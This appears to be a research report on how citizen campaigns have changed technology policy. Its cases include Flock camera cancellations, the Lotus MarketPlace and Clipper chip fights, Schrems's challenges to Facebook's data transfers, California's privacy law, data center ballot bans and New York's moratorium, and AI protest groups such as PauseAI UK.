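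About 90 of the endings in Secure Justice's count came in August 2026, four times as many as in July. A run of stories about misuse, including police officers who faced criminal charges for it, explains the rise better than state action does. The stories appeared when local groups were already protesting. Many officials had also discovered late that federal agencies were searching their data, according to Michigan Public (2026), although Flock says that each customer controls who sees its records. *Where the backlash against Flock Safety is having the biggest impact* (Smalley, 2026) reports that Texas's governor stopped state agencies from paying for Flock cameras on 28 August and that Florida barred plate readers from state highways on 31 August. Those orders came too late to explain most of the August endings, but they contributed to some in September.

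When one city ends its Flock contract, others may also become more likely to end theirs. Police value Flock partly because they can search other places' cameras, so the network becomes less useful each time a place leaves. The mayor of Richmond, Virginia, gave this as a reason for not renewing the city's contract. If other officials reason the same way, a volunteer group that wins in one town also weakens the case for the cameras in other towns.

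Larger cities have responded differently. San Diego's council voted unanimously in November 2026 to end its Flock contract, with some members reversing their earlier support for the cameras, according to *San Diego Ends Flock Contract* (2026), published by the campaign site DeFlock The USA. KQED's *As Bay Area Cities Break Up With Flock, Pushback to Surveillance Mounts* (2026) reports that a 16-year-old in San Francisco started a local group to oppose the city's roughly 400 cameras, but the mayor and several supervisors still support them. The city's contract comes up for renewal in February 2027.

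After a city cancels a contract, a later council can still sign another or buy similar cameras from a competitor. Albany, California, rejected a replacement contract with Motorola in September 2026, three days before its Flock contract expired. That month, the city council in El Paso, Texas, went further by shutting down a network of 150 cameras and forbidding city officials to install any more without council approval. The approval requirement applies the main rule of Oakland's ordinance to one technology.

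## When have privacy campaigners won through companies, courts or the threat of a vote?

A surveillance ordinance works because a city council controls what the police buy. But companies hold much of the personal data that worries people, and no council controls what they do with it. Privacy campaigners have therefore looked for other leverage. In four well-known cases, they relied on angry customers, a petition combined with a technical flaw, a lawsuit, and an initiative heading for the ballot.

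### A consumer database on disc

In April 1990 Lotus Development, a software company in Cambridge, Massachusetts, announced MarketPlace: Households, a set of compact discs for Macintosh computers. The discs held names, addresses and marketing information for 120 million Americans. Reason's *Secrets for Sale* gives the price as $695, plus fees for lists. The owner of a new restaurant, for example, could have printed a list of young, affluent people living nearby. Large companies could already get such lists, and Lotus wanted to sell them to small ones.

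The data came from Equifax, one of the three largest American credit bureaus. It took names and addresses from its credit files, inferred people's sex from their first names and sorted them into age ranges by date of birth. Most people did not know that credit bureaus sold information to marketers. Lotus and Equifax had expected some concern, so they ran focus groups, left out telephone numbers and designed the software to prevent searches for a person by name. People could also ask to have their names removed.

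In *Policy to Avoid a Privacy Disaster*, Culnan (2019) traces the protest to that autumn, when a privacy organisation hosted a demonstration of the product and invited a Wall Street Journal reporter. Gizmodo found a syndicated copy of the resulting article from 18 November, which warned that the discs listed shopping habits and likely income levels. The article and comments on it soon appeared in the RISKS Digest, an online forum about the dangers of computer systems, and readers copied them to other networks. Someone also circulated the email address of Lotus's chief executive, Jim Manzi, and angry customers wrote to him.

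Some of the anger came from a misunderstanding. One letter-writer thought the discs would reveal people's actual salaries, but they gave only broad income ranges, mostly based on where people lived.

Accounts agree on the figure of 30,000 but differ on what it refers to. Culnan and Garfinkel say in their April 1991 column *New Privacy Threats* that about 30,000 people asked Lotus to remove their names. Reason describes letters of complaint, many sent by email. A chapter in *Technology and Privacy Policy*, a collection from the federal telecommunications agency NTIA, says all 30,000 arrived electronically in Manzi's mailbox. The figure seems most likely to refer to removal requests, because Garfinkel was writing within months of the events and Culnan had studied the case in detail.

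Removal requests may also help explain why the product was cancelled. Lotus could not delete a name from a disc it had already sold, whereas a company that keeps its mailing list on a central computer can delete one at once. The two companies cancelled the product on 23 January 1991, about two months before the discs were due to ship. Forrette (1991) reposted their statement to an online newsgroup in *Press Release of Lotus Decision on Household Database*. In it, the companies blamed public concern, "misunderstanding of the product" and the unexpected cost of dealing with privacy. Manzi added that the product was "not part of our core business". According to Garfinkel, some customers had threatened to stop buying Lotus's flagship product, the spreadsheet 1-2-3.

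The protest very probably caused the cancellation. No law prohibited the product, and the companies had already considered privacy and decided to go ahead. The cost they complained of came largely from people wanting to be left out. Professional advocates deserve part of the credit, because the ACLU and Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility (CPSR), a membership organisation with a Washington office, both opposed the product. But much of the protest spread online from person to person, at almost no cost.

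In August 1991 Equifax went further and said it would stop selling marketing data except for credit-related purposes. It also urged Congress to make its competitors stop. But about a decade later Equifax announced that it would buy a company with a huge database of email lists and combine that database with its own direct-marketing database, according to American Banker's *Equifax in Direct Marketing Play*.

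In 2000 the FTC, the federal consumer protection agency, imposed a firmer limit by barring another credit bureau, Trans Union, from selling marketing lists based on credit reports to buyers without a legally authorised purpose. Garfinkel had argued in 1991 that fighting one product at a time could not work for long, because for every product that attracted publicity, dozens of databases did not.

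### The Clipper chip

Many of the campaigners opposed the Clipper chip, which the Clinton administration announced in April 1993. The chip would encrypt telephone calls with a strong cipher designed by the National Security Agency (NSA). Under an arrangement called key escrow, the government would keep a copy of each chip's key, split between two agencies, and investigators with legal authority for a wiretap could obtain both halves.

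Manufacturers had a reason to accept the chip, because products containing it would be exportable. American law treated encryption as a munition, so companies needed a licence to sell strong encryption abroad. Nobody had to use the chip, so it was unclear why a criminal would. EPIC's *Efforts to Ban Encryption in the 1990s* describes internal documents showing that the FBI thought this type of encryption would have to be compulsory.

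The campaigners wanted the administration to withdraw the chip. In early 1994 CPSR gathered roughly 50,000 signatures on an email petition, a large number when few people were online. But that February, while the petition was circulating, the government adopted the chip as a voluntary standard for federal agencies. The petition could still have discouraged companies from using the chip or made officials more cautious later, but it is hard to find a decision that it changed.

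The technical criticism came from Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T's Bell Laboratories. The NSA had given him a device containing a related chip to experiment with. He found that the safeguard meant to guarantee government access was weak, so a user could keep the strong encryption and lock officials out. The *New York Times* put the story at the top of its front page.

Accounts differ on how much the flaw mattered. *Doomed to Repeat History?* (Kehl, Wilson and Bankston, 2015) calls it the "final death blow" for the chip. Stewart Baker, formerly the NSA's top lawyer, objects in a passage quoted in *A history of backdoors* (2015) that Blaze's paper did not question the security the chip gave its users. Baker is right about that, but the flaw did undermine the government's reason for wanting the chip. Blaze himself writes in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* (2011) that his paper may have hastened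 the end but that key escrow would probably have failed anyway.

One of his reasons was cost, since Clipper required special hardware just as software was making encryption almost free. AT&T was the only company that ever produced a full product based on the system, a telephone device that sold for more than $1,000. It had originally planned to use ordinary encryption, and switched after the government agreed to buy a significant number of the new devices. The product was already in trouble before Blaze published anything, because it needed the government, Clipper's sponsor, as a customer.

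Opposition from industry probably mattered most to the wider policy. For *A Milestone in Encryption Control*, Jarvis and Martin interviewed eleven people involved in the dispute, including officials, executives and privacy advocates. They conclude that the decisive argument was that foreign customers would not buy American products if the American government could get the keys. Microsoft led much of the lobbying, often through trade associations. Bruce McConnell, who co-chaired the administration's committee on encryption, called industry "the strongest voice and the biggest factor". None of the eleven named Blaze's paper as the deciding factor.

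The two accounts differ partly because Kehl and colleagues explain why the chip failed, while Jarvis and Martin explain why the government gave up key escrow altogether, which took until about 1997. In between, officials proposed software versions and offered to let private companies hold the keys. Blaze's finding may well have hurt the chip badly without ending the policy.

Jarvis and Martin may also underrate public protest, because it is not one of the four explanations they test. Their one clear dissenter, Richard George of the NSA, gave more weight to court rulings against the export rules and to a public he remembered as "up in arms". Baker thought privacy groups could not have won alone but were formidable when they had Silicon Valley on their side. That seems about right, since the petition and the civil liberties groups showed that people objected, and the companies could tell Congress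 and the White House the consequences of ignoring them.

The government lifted nearly all its limits on exporting retail encryption products in September 1999. In 2013, documents leaked by Edward Snowden showed that the NSA had been secretly trying to weaken commercial encryption. Jarvis and Martin think the government may have put more money into covert methods because it had lost the public argument. If so, the campaigners lost some of the privacy they had fought for even though their legal victory stood.

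### A student's complaints against Facebook

Max Schrems, an Austrian law student, heard a Facebook lawyer speak to his class during a semester in California. He came away thinking the company did not take European privacy law seriously. In 2011 he used his rights under that law to ask Facebook for the data it held on him, and received more than 1,200 pages, including messages he had deleted.

Schrems and some fellow students formed a group called Europe versus Facebook. Facebook ran its European business from Dublin, so the group filed 22 complaints with Ireland's data protection commissioner, which anyone could do without paying a fee or hiring a lawyer. The group wanted Facebook to collect less data and delete what users had asked it to delete. The commissioner audited Facebook, which switched off automatic face tagging in Europe in 2012. But Schrems never got the formal decisions he wanted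 and eventually withdrew those complaints.

In a separate complaint in June 2013, Schrems went much further and asked the commissioner to stop Facebook from sending personal data to the United States. European law generally lets companies send personal data abroad only if it will be adequately protected there. Thousands of American companies relied on an arrangement called Safe Harbour, under which they certified that they followed certain privacy principles. After Snowden's disclosures, Schrems argued that these promises meant little if American intelligence agencies could obtain the data anyway.

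The commissioner refused to investigate. Schrems challenged the refusal in Ireland's High Court, which referred the central question to the Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court. The cost of such a case would normally deter a student, but donors helped pay for it and an Irish judge capped the costs he would owe if he lost. On 6 October 2015 the Court of Justice struck down Safe Harbour. It also held that national regulators must examine complaints like his even when the European Commission has approved the arrangement being challenged.

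The Commission and the American government negotiated a replacement, and then another.

| Arrangement | Adopted | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| Safe Harbour | 2000 | Struck down in October 2015 |
| Privacy Shield | July 2016 | Struck down in July 2020, in a second case involving Schrems |
| Data Privacy Framework | July 2023 | Survived a challenge in the EU's General Court in September 2025; the challenger, a French politician, appealed |

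Companies mostly kept transferring data in the gaps between these arrangements by switching to standard contracts that the Commission had approved in advance. The 2020 ruling left those contracts valid but required companies to check whether the destination country's law would prevent the promises in them from being kept. In May 2023 the Irish regulator fined Facebook's parent company, Meta, €1.2 billion over its transfers and ordered it to suspend them. The new framework took effect before the suspension did.

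Schrems therefore won twice on adoption, if striking down a rule counts the same as passing one, but achieved much less in practice. Europeans gained some concessions after the rulings. Privacy Shield gave them an American official to complain to, and its successor gave them a review body called the Data Protection Review Court. A 2022 presidential order also requires American surveillance to be necessary and proportionate. But a later president can revoke that order, and Schrems has criticised the new framework as largely a copy of the old one.

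Schrems's influence is easier to establish than that of most campaigners, because the court was ruling on his complaint. However, the Commission had begun renegotiating Safe Harbour in 2013, and Snowden's documents supplied most of the facts. Without Schrems, Safe Harbour would probably have become somewhat stricter, but it would have been much less likely to end suddenly or to leave a legal standard that its replacements also had to meet.

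The campaign also grew from a volunteer effort into a professional advocacy organisation. In 2017 Schrems helped found noyb, short for "none of your business", and sought €250,000 from the public for its first year. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation lets people authorise nonprofits to bring complaints for them, and noyb filed complaints against Google and three services owned by Facebook on the day the law took effect in May 2018. It now relies on paid lawyers and technologists. The second ruling came seven years after the 2013 complaint, and few student groups stay together that long.

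### The initiative that California's legislature wanted to avoid

Alastair Mactaggart, a San Francisco property developer, became interested in privacy after a Google engineer told him at a party that people would be alarmed to learn how much the company knew about them. He drafted a statewide ballot measure with two main collaborators, Rick Arney and Mary Stone Ross. The measure would have let Californians find out what data a company had collected on them, stop the company from selling it, and sue over violations.

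Mactaggart spent more than $3 million on the campaign, which hired people to collect signatures. It submitted about 629,000 and needed roughly 366,000 valid ones. Google, Facebook and three telecommunications companies each gave $200,000 to a committee against the measure. Facebook dropped its opposition in April 2018, soon after the public learned that Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm, had obtained data on tens of millions of its users.

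California lets sponsors withdraw a qualified initiative up to a fixed date, which in 2018 was 28 June. Mactaggart offered to withdraw his if legislators passed an acceptable law first. They had a strong reason to agree, because they cannot freely amend a law that voters pass, and changing his would have required a 70 percent vote. Companies disliked the bill too, but they could lobby to amend an ordinary law the following year.

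Legislators replaced the text of an existing bill on 21 June and passed it unanimously on 28 June. The governor signed it the same day, and Mactaggart withdrew the initiative. The resulting California Consumer Privacy Act gave people a right to have companies delete their data, which the initiative had not included. In return, it largely confined private lawsuits to data breaches and left most enforcement to the state's attorney general.

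The bill's history is the best evidence that the initiative caused the law. It began as a much narrower proposal about internet providers, which stalled in the legislature in September 2017 after heavy industry lobbying. Nine months later, legislators took a week to pass a far broader version under the same bill number. The Facebook scandal had made privacy more popular in the meantime, but it cannot explain why they had to finish by 28 June.

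The law took effect in 2020. Mactaggart worried that companies would weaken it, so he paid for most of a second campaign, for Proposition 24, which voters approved that November with 56 percent support. The measure created a state privacy agency and allowed legislators to amend the law only in ways consistent with protecting privacy. Some civil liberties groups thought the measure too weak, and the ACLU's California branches opposed it. A 2023 law required the agency to build a system that lets residents ask every registered data broker to delete their information with a single request.

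Mactaggart's campaign began with one of the smallest teams in this history, and he worked on it unpaid. But it depended on his money, so it mainly shows what a wealthy person can do with California's initiative system. Mendocino's volunteers, by contrast, had to win over only one small county.

### What each route requires

A protest against a company needs the fewest resources, provided the company has something to lose. Lotus sold spreadsheets to many of the people who were angry with it. Equifax was less vulnerable because consumers rarely dealt with it directly, and a little-known data broker is even less vulnerable to mass emails. A company that backs down can also reverse its decision later, and the decision doesn't bind other companies.

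One person can start a lawsuit but needs legal standing, the right to bring the case. Schrems had it because he used Facebook and European law entitled him to complain about how it handled his data. American federal courts usually require a concrete injury, which is often hard to show when a company has only collected or shared information. A campaigner with standing still needs lawyers, protection against the other side's legal costs, and several years to pursue the case. One person can also start technical criticism, though Blaze had rare expertise, a salary and managers who defended his right to publish.

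The money or volunteer work needed for a ballot threat depends mainly on how many signatures are required. Iowa City's petitioners needed only 2,500. Opponents of data centers have also used local ballot measures. For a statewide measure in California, a group without a rich backer would need either a very large volunteer network or several million dollars.

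## How have residents' groups stopped or delayed data centers?

A data center is a building that houses computer servers and the equipment that powers and cools them. *The People Say No* (2026), a toolkit for residents from the advocacy organisation MediaJustice, calls data centers "giant warehouses". Companies train and run AI models on thousands of chips at once, so the growth of AI has led to many new data centers, some of them very large.

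Builders measure a data center's size by how much electricity it can draw. A 25-megawatt center, the size at which many local limits begin, can use about as much power as 20,000 American homes. In New York, requests to connect data centers to the grid had reached nearly 12,000 megawatts by May 2026. More than 8,000 of those megawatts were requested in 2025, according to DLA Piper's *Executive Order pauses DEC permits for data centers in New York* (2026).

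Residents have more leverage over a data center than over a company's software because a data center needs a physical site. The developer often needs the land rezoned, since many large sites are zoned for farming or housing. The local council or county board decides on rezoning in public, usually after a hearing, and in some states residents can petition to put the decision to a public vote.

The developer may also want city water, an electricity connection, building and environmental permits, and a tax break. Residents have less say over some of these. A council can refuse a local tax break, but state regulators oversee most electricity connections, and officials usually have to grant a building permit to anyone who meets the requirements. If the land is already zoned for industry, the project may not need a vote by any elected body.

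### The votes of 3 November 2026

On 3 November 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centers. They chose to limit data centers in 40 of them, according to *Data Centers on the Ballot* (Montminy, 2026), a tracker published by a lobbying firm. Ohio had 21 of the measures and Illinois had seven. Of the 38 measures counted in September, residents had put 31 on the ballot through petitions, and local governing bodies had referred the other seven.

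Many of the 40 results do not halt anything, although some accounts call them all moratoriums. The table covers all 50 local measures of 2026, including six that voters decided earlier in the year and three due in December.

| Type of measure | Number in 2026 | Example | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bans, size caps and moratoriums | 24 | Piqua, Ohio, banned data centers outright | Binding |
| Advisory questions | 10 | Bloomington, Illinois, asked whether to pause data centers | Not binding |
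| Votes on a specific project | 9 | Wilmington, Ohio, voted on rezoning for one project | Usually decides whether the project survives |
| Approval and zoning rules | 7 | A Wisconsin community now requires voter approval for any development above $450 million | Sets conditions that a project can still meet |

Size caps are less strict than outright bans because they still allow small data centers, and a developer may be able to design a project to stay just under the limit. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) lists four Ohio communities (Conneaut, Defiance, Oregon and Sunbury) that banned only data centers above 25 megawatts. Five others, including Piqua and Granville, banned all data centers.

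In the village of Perry, Ohio, more than 87 percent of voters instead approved a measure that requires developers to accept noise limits and offer financial guarantees before they receive local tax breaks (Rogelberg, 2026, *Ohio already has 125 local data center moratoriums*).

The one exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected extra review requirements for industrial developments, including data centers. The requirements covered industry in general, so the result is weak evidence that Harwood's voters wanted a data center.

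The campaigns probably changed few of these results, because public opinion was already one-sided. A Gallup poll published in May 2026 found that about 70 percent of Americans opposed a data center in their area, and in an October poll 71 percent of Ohioans favoured a temporary ban on new ones. The volunteers did get the question onto the ballot, as Mendocino's organisers had done with engineered crops. They also chose where to collect signatures, and presumably avoided towns where they expected to lose.

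### A local win and a statewide failure

In Wilmington, Ohio, the city rezoned four sites from rural residential to light industrial, a change required before a data center could be built there. Residents then voted on each site in a separate referendum, and about 80 percent of voters opposed the rezoning each time.

This is strong evidence of the opponents' influence because the city had already approved the rezoning, which would have stood without the referendums. The margin also suggests that the opponents did not need an exceptional campaign once the question was on the ballot. The developer could ask the city to rezone the land again, but to approve the request, the council would have to overrule four out of five voters.

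A vote may achieve less once construction has begun. In Trenton, Ohio, 80 percent of voters approved a ban that its organisers hope will keep out an 18-building Amazon Web Services data center. Rogelberg reports that the ban probably won't affect a four-building campus Amazon is already building nearby. Voters in Ashville chose to block a campus already under construction. Such a vote may be harder to enforce, since courts often protect a developer who has valid permits and has begun to build.

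The clearest failure was also in Ohio, where a group proposed an amendment to the state constitution to ban data centers above 25 megawatts. It needed 413,487 signatures by 1 July 2026 and did not collect them. Its backers are now aiming for November 2027, but *2026 vote will impact potential ballot issue to ban big data centers* (Kasler, 2026) reports that record turnout in November has made their task harder. Ohio bases the number of signatures required on the votes cast in the latest election for governor, so high turnout raises it.

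The number of signatures required was a more obvious obstacle than a lack of public support, which does not seem to explain the failure. Four months later, several Ohio communities approved local bans with the same 25-megawatt limit, some by very large margins, though a permanent statewide ban might have been less popular. Alastair Mactaggart's privacy campaign in California had overcome the same obstacle by paying people to collect signatures.

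### How the groups work

The most detailed account of the organisers' methods comes from a University of Pittsburgh study based on interviews with 25 participants between July and September 2026. Two of the researchers and a community organiser from Indiana describe the study in *How Data Center Organizers Do Their Work, and Where It Goes Next* (Totoni, Gustafson and Jackson, 2026). Many of the people involved had never tried to influence local government before.

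The core members of these groups plan in private, at kitchen tables or on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. One participant said their Signal group admitted only people the members knew personally. To apply pressure, the same people try to fill public hearings, using Facebook, email lists, phone calls and yard signs. They want residents to speak, in person or online, partly so that the objections go into the official record.

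Residents cannot attend private meetings between officials and developers, so they file public records requests, sometimes through a lawyer, and keep the documents on shared drives. Oakland's privacy volunteers had used records requests the same way against the Domain Awareness Center. Some data center groups also collect their own evidence with phones, pole cameras and drones.

Finding a lawyer can be difficult. One organiser called between 55 and 70 attorneys, and most did not answer. The groups pay their lawyers with money from online appeals, T-shirt sales and collection buckets. They also get advice from statewide coalitions and look for draft ordinances on other groups' websites.

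Totoni and colleagues say that the communities that win share mutual trust and focus. The study can't establish this without comparing them with groups that lost, whose members may have trusted each other just as much. The groups' technology can't explain who won either, because every participant reported using every kind of channel in the study except their own media, such as a podcast or a YouTube channel. If all the groups worked in much the same way, something else probably decided who won, perhaps the council, the site or the developer's patience.

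### How many projects have they stopped?

Several organisations count the projects that local opposition has affected. Data Center Watch, a research project of the company 10a Labs, counts blocked and delayed projects together. Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026) gives its first-quarter figures, and TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026) gives those for the second quarter. McLaren's *Data center cancellations double* (2026) reports third-quarter figures from Relae, which tracks cancellations. Heatmap News' *Data Center Cancellations Top $260 Billion in 2026* (2026) gives the largest figure for cancellations alone.

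| Compiled by | Period in 2026 | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data Center Watch | January to March | Blocked or delayed | At least 75 projects, about $130 billion |
| Data Center Watch | April to June | Blocked or delayed | 45 projects, $68 billion |
| Relae | July to September | Stopped | 16 projects, $64 billion |
| Heatmap Pro | January to early October | Cancelled | More than $260 billion |

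Relae counted 16 canceled projects, more than double the seven in the same quarter of 2025. Its count leaves out projects that were only delayed, so the fall from 75 projects to 16 does not mean that opposition weakened.

The dollar figures are less reliable than the project counts. They represent planned spending, and a developer can announce a large sum before securing land or power. The trackers also disagree. Johnson (2026), in *Data center cancellations in Q3 doubled*, gives Relae's total since 2024 as $271 million, which must mean $271 billion because a single quarter came to $64 billion. Even the corrected total, which covers almost three years, is barely above Heatmap's total for about nine months.

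Relae's count is the most useful for judging influence because it includes how each project ended. Local governments formally denied seven of the 16 projects and stopped another four with zoning bans. A public body made the decision in those 11 cases, so we can fairly easily see how residents could have influenced it. The developers withdrew the other five. Relae attributes these withdrawals to opposition too, but a developer can also withdraw because it has lost a customer or cannot get enough electricity, and it may find blaming residents less embarrassing than admitting this.

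These losses have not stopped the industry from growing. Industrial Info Resources' *U.S. Data Center Construction Starts Still Soaring* describes the delays and moratoriums as real but "not the whole story." Construction might have grown faster without the opposition.

### New York's moratorium

Opponents have also taken the issue to state governments. State legislators filed more than 300 bills on data centers in the first six weeks of 2026, and members of both parties proposed statewide moratoriums. According to Data Center Watch, Maine came within one House vote of becoming the first state to adopt a ban.

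New York's legislature passed the Responsible Data Center Development Act on 4 June 2026. The votes were 44–16 in the Senate and 102–39 in the Assembly, according to Best Law Firms' *New York State Legislature Passes First-in-the-Nation Data Center Moratorium*. The bill included a one-year halt to permits for the largest data centers. Governor Kathy Hochul did not sign it. On 14 July she issued Executive Order 62, which made New York the first state to impose a moratorium. The order covered fewer projects than the bill.

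| | Executive Order 62 | The legislature's bill |
|---|---|---|
| Size at which the pause applies | 50 megawatts | 20 megawatts |
| Length of the pause | Until the state finishes an environmental study | One year |
| Projects already under way | Exempt if the state had declared the permit application complete before 14 July | Exempt if construction has begun by the time the law takes effect |
| Other requirements | Tells agencies to study the effects and consider rules on costs | New water and electricity rates, renewable energy and labour rules, and public hearings |
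| Status on 2 December 2026 | In force | Passed but unsigned |

The order has no fixed end date, although news reports often call it a one-year pause. According to the law firm Anderson Kill, the pause lasts until the state submits its final study, which is due within 12 months. A late study would therefore extend the pause.

The order is also narrower than a full moratorium, pausing only environmental permits that the state has discretion to refuse. A project that needs only local approvals can go ahead, according to Foley's *New York just pressed pause on large data center permitting* (2026). Even so, Bisnow's *N.Y. Governor Signs First Statewide Data Center Moratorium, Halting $10B Of Development* (2026) puts the value of the affected projects at $10 billion.

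Residents' groups can claim less credit for this order than Ohio's petitioners can for their local bans. Hochul's office said she wanted to address residents' concerns faster than negotiations over the bill would allow (Hughes, 2026, *Hochul puts one-year pause on large data centers in New York State*). That suggests local opposition had put the issue on her agenda. But both chambers had already passed a stricter bill by wide margins, and Hochul was running for re-election against a Republican who opposed a moratorium. She may have acted partly to get a milder version in place first, much as California's legislators did with privacy in 2018.

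Campaigners kept pressing for the bill after the order. About 200 people gathered at a natural area in Lansing, in upstate New York, to support it, according to *Pressure builds on Hochul to sign broader data center bill* (2026). Dalban (2026) reports in *New York Lawmakers Say the State's Data Center Moratorium Doesn't Go Far* that the bill's sponsor, Senator Kristen Gonzalez, spoke at another rally on 2 December. The governor had still not signed the bill.

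### When the state wants the project

The New York order leaves towns free to be stricter than the state, but Totoni and colleagues note that some other states' laws let the state override local decisions on parts of a project. They cite Hilliard, Ohio, which in September 2026 dropped its appeal over a permit for gas fuel cells to power a data center. They also report that many local officials fear their state won't let them pass a moratorium. That fear can keep a small town from restricting a project even where no court has ruled against a local limit, because the town may not want to pay for a lawsuit.

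Ohio's councils and townships had not been deterred, since about 125 local moratoriums were in force in the state by the autumn of 2026. But one state law could end them all, as Oregon's legislature ended most local rules on engineered seeds. The size of the vote in November makes such a law politically riskier but not legally harder to pass.

States also influence local decisions through taxes. Indiana created incentives for data centers in 2019, and a more recent law sharply reduced its property taxes. Towns that lost revenue as a result have a strong reason to welcome a large new taxpayer. Totoni and colleagues argue that officials in several states have come to rely on the industry to make up for lost tax revenue, and that residents find it hard to challenge the belief that it can.

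The industry's supporters have a serious argument that a town refusing a data center gives up the jobs, new infrastructure and property tax revenue it could bring. Bruce Blakeman, Hochul's Republican opponent, said a moratorium was too broad and would make New York "less competitive with other states". He wanted each community to judge each application and to receive adequate incentives if it hosted a data center. President Trump said that communities opposed to data centers "want to end up being backwards and poor", according to Uko (2026), in *Local opposition blocked $68 billion worth of data center projects*.

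A data center brings a town less tax revenue if the town or state has already exempted the developer from much of the tax. Ohio's sales tax exemption for data centers cost far more than the state expected, and the state has paused it. Hochul said she would try to end New York's exemption in 2027. Perry's voters seem to have accepted part of the industry's case, since their measure still allows tax breaks for developers who offer enough in return.

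Some residents have tried to remove the officials who approved a project. Montminy lists recall elections over data center decisions, and the legal tools in the Pittsburgh study included a state recall form that organisers had found online. A recall can make other officials more cautious, but replacing a council member does not by itself cancel a permit or reverse a rezoning.

Data centers also became an issue in national politics. Sherrod Brown, a Democrat, made them central to his successful US Senate campaign in Ohio and called his opponent "the face of data centers". Later in November, some leading House Democrats urged a national moratorium. Developers would find a national moratorium much harder to avoid by moving, but so far it is only a proposal.

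### Do these measures govern AI?

These measures regulate buildings and do not restrict what an AI system may do or set rules for how a company must test one before releasing it. Trapnell reports that voters worried mainly about demand for water and electricity, the amount of land involved, strain on local grids, and noise from cooling systems and generators. Hochul gave similar reasons for her order, mentioning water and noise and saying that progress "shouldn't arrive with a higher utility bill" (King, 2026, *Hochul draws cheers, jeers over statewide data center moratorium*).

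The terms of her order fit those reasons. The state's study will examine energy, water, air quality, noise and the effects on disadvantaged communities. The order applies to large data centers whether they train AI models or store photographs. It exempts Empire AI, a state-backed research computing consortium, which would be odd if the purpose were to restrain AI.

Residents may not give all their reasons in public. A zoning board can act on noise and traffic but not on a general dislike of AI, so residents who worry about both noise and AI have good reason to talk about noise. Some AI protest groups also oppose data centers. But concern about bills and water is enough to explain most of the opposition, and it probably brought in many people who would never have joined a campaign about AI.

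A developer that loses in one town can also try another. Counts of cancelled projects do not show how many reappear elsewhere, so the $260 billion total could greatly overstate how much computing capacity the opposition prevented. Moving still takes time, and developers will find fewer willing towns as local bans spread, which is why some campaigners ask whether such limits could slow frontier AI. It hardly matters to the Wilmington voters who wanted to keep four sites rural if the data center opens in another county, but people who want fewer data centers overall have not succeeded if a project only moves.

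## What have volunteer AI protest groups done, and what changed as a result?

Local limits on data centers don't stop companies from training any model they like on the computers they already have. The AI protest groups that have appeared since 2023 want to restrict the models themselves. This is far more than Oakland's or Mendocino's volunteers asked for, and no city council can do it. Most of the groups fear that companies will build AI that people cannot control and that could kill everyone.

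### The groups and their money

Joep Meindertsma started PauseAI in 2023 as a server on the chat platform Discord, and a handful of people came to its first protest that May. Da Rui and Fournes (2026) write in *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement* that it had since spread to more than 15 countries on less than $600,000. Both work for PauseAI and were appealing for donations, so they had a reason to stress how little it had spent. The sum is about a fifth of what Alastair Mactaggart spent on one California privacy initiative.

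Until late 2025, about twenty people shared PauseAI's leadership, and different people attended each meeting. The group now has a small paid team under Maxime Fournes, who had volunteered for it for two years. In mid-2026 it expected to run out of money in October, but a donation then extended its funding by about two months. Its Australian chapter said its volunteers would continue whether or not the money ran out.

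PauseAI US is a separate organisation with its own staff, including an organising director who lobbies Congress and helps volunteers do the same.

| Group | Main demand | Usual methods |
|---|---|---|
| PauseAI | A binding treaty to pause advanced general-purpose AI | Lawful protests, letters, meetings with politicians |
| StopAI | A permanent ban on superintelligent AI | Civil disobedience |
| Stop the AI Race | A deal between the United States and China to end the race | Rallies and marches |
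| Pull the Plug | Democratic control and regulation of AI | Marches and public assemblies |
| Humans in Control | An international agreement not to build AI that people cannot control | Community talks, questions to election candidates |

StopAI started in 2024. Pull the Plug, a British group that was still new in early 2026, is unlike the others in that it is mainly concerned with harms AI already causes. Its concerns include misinformation, surveillance, the use of copyrighted work and damage to the environment.

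Humans in Control is harder to classify because its paid staff recruit and train volunteers, who then lead their own teams. If those teams learn to run without close direction from staff, it will be a volunteer group by the usual definition, but the group said it was too early to tell. Vael Gates founded it in January 2026, and Jon Warnow, a co-founder of the climate group 350.org, took over as director in August. It wants whoever wins the 2028 presidential election to act on AI in early 2029, so it is organising in states that vote early in the primaries.

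### PauseAI UK in Parliament

PauseAI's British chapter is the best case to study because its director, Joseph Miller, has publicly answered detailed questions about it. *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI* (Foot, 2026) reports that the chapter's first protest, outside Google DeepMind's London office in 2023, consisted of Miller and one other man. By early 2026 the chapter cost about £100,000 a year to run, and PauseAI's central organisation paid all of it. Miller estimated that about 20 volunteers spent more than three hours a month on background work and that perhaps 100 would fairly reliably turn up when asked.

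| Date | What the group did | Response | Level of influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Published an open letter to Google DeepMind | More than 60 politicians signed | Access |
| October 2025 | Screened a film about a California AI bill in Parliament | Two MPs, one peer and four or five staff came | Access |
| December 2025 | Proposed and helped organise a debate on AI safety | MPs held the debate | Agenda |
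| Early 2026 | Proposed amendments to a cybersecurity bill | One MP tabled one of them | Agenda |

Some of these details come from an exchange that followed a fundraising appeal by Miller. He had written that the screening informed MPs and peers, and that the group's work on the debate put it in a good position to get amendments proposed. A reader asked how many politicians had attended the screening and how many had used the speech notes the group wrote for the debate.

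Miller agreed that the screening had been quite small. He believed three MPs had used the notes: Ben Lake, Iqbal Mohamed and Shockat Adam. Mohamed then tabled the amendment and also asked for the group's advice when he had a chance to question ministers. Lake did not table the amendment he was offered but kept answering messages. There is good reason to believe Miller's answers, because they made the group's record look more modest than the appeal had.

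The debate took place in Westminster Hall, a second chamber where MPs discuss a subject without voting on laws. The group proposed the debate, so it probably deserves some credit for getting AI safety onto the agenda that day. Several MPs who had signed the August letter also spoke. The letter may have drawn them in, but MPs who already worried about AI would have been the most likely both to sign and to speak.

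The amendment was to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. One of the group's proposals would have created a way to report new uses of AI in cyberattacks to the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. Miller was still looking for MPs to co-sign Mohamed's amendment when he answered the questions. Lake, Mohamed and Adam were all outside the governing Labour Party, which had a large majority, so the amendment was unlikely to pass without ministers' support. Tabling it counts as getting onto the agenda, but not as adoption.

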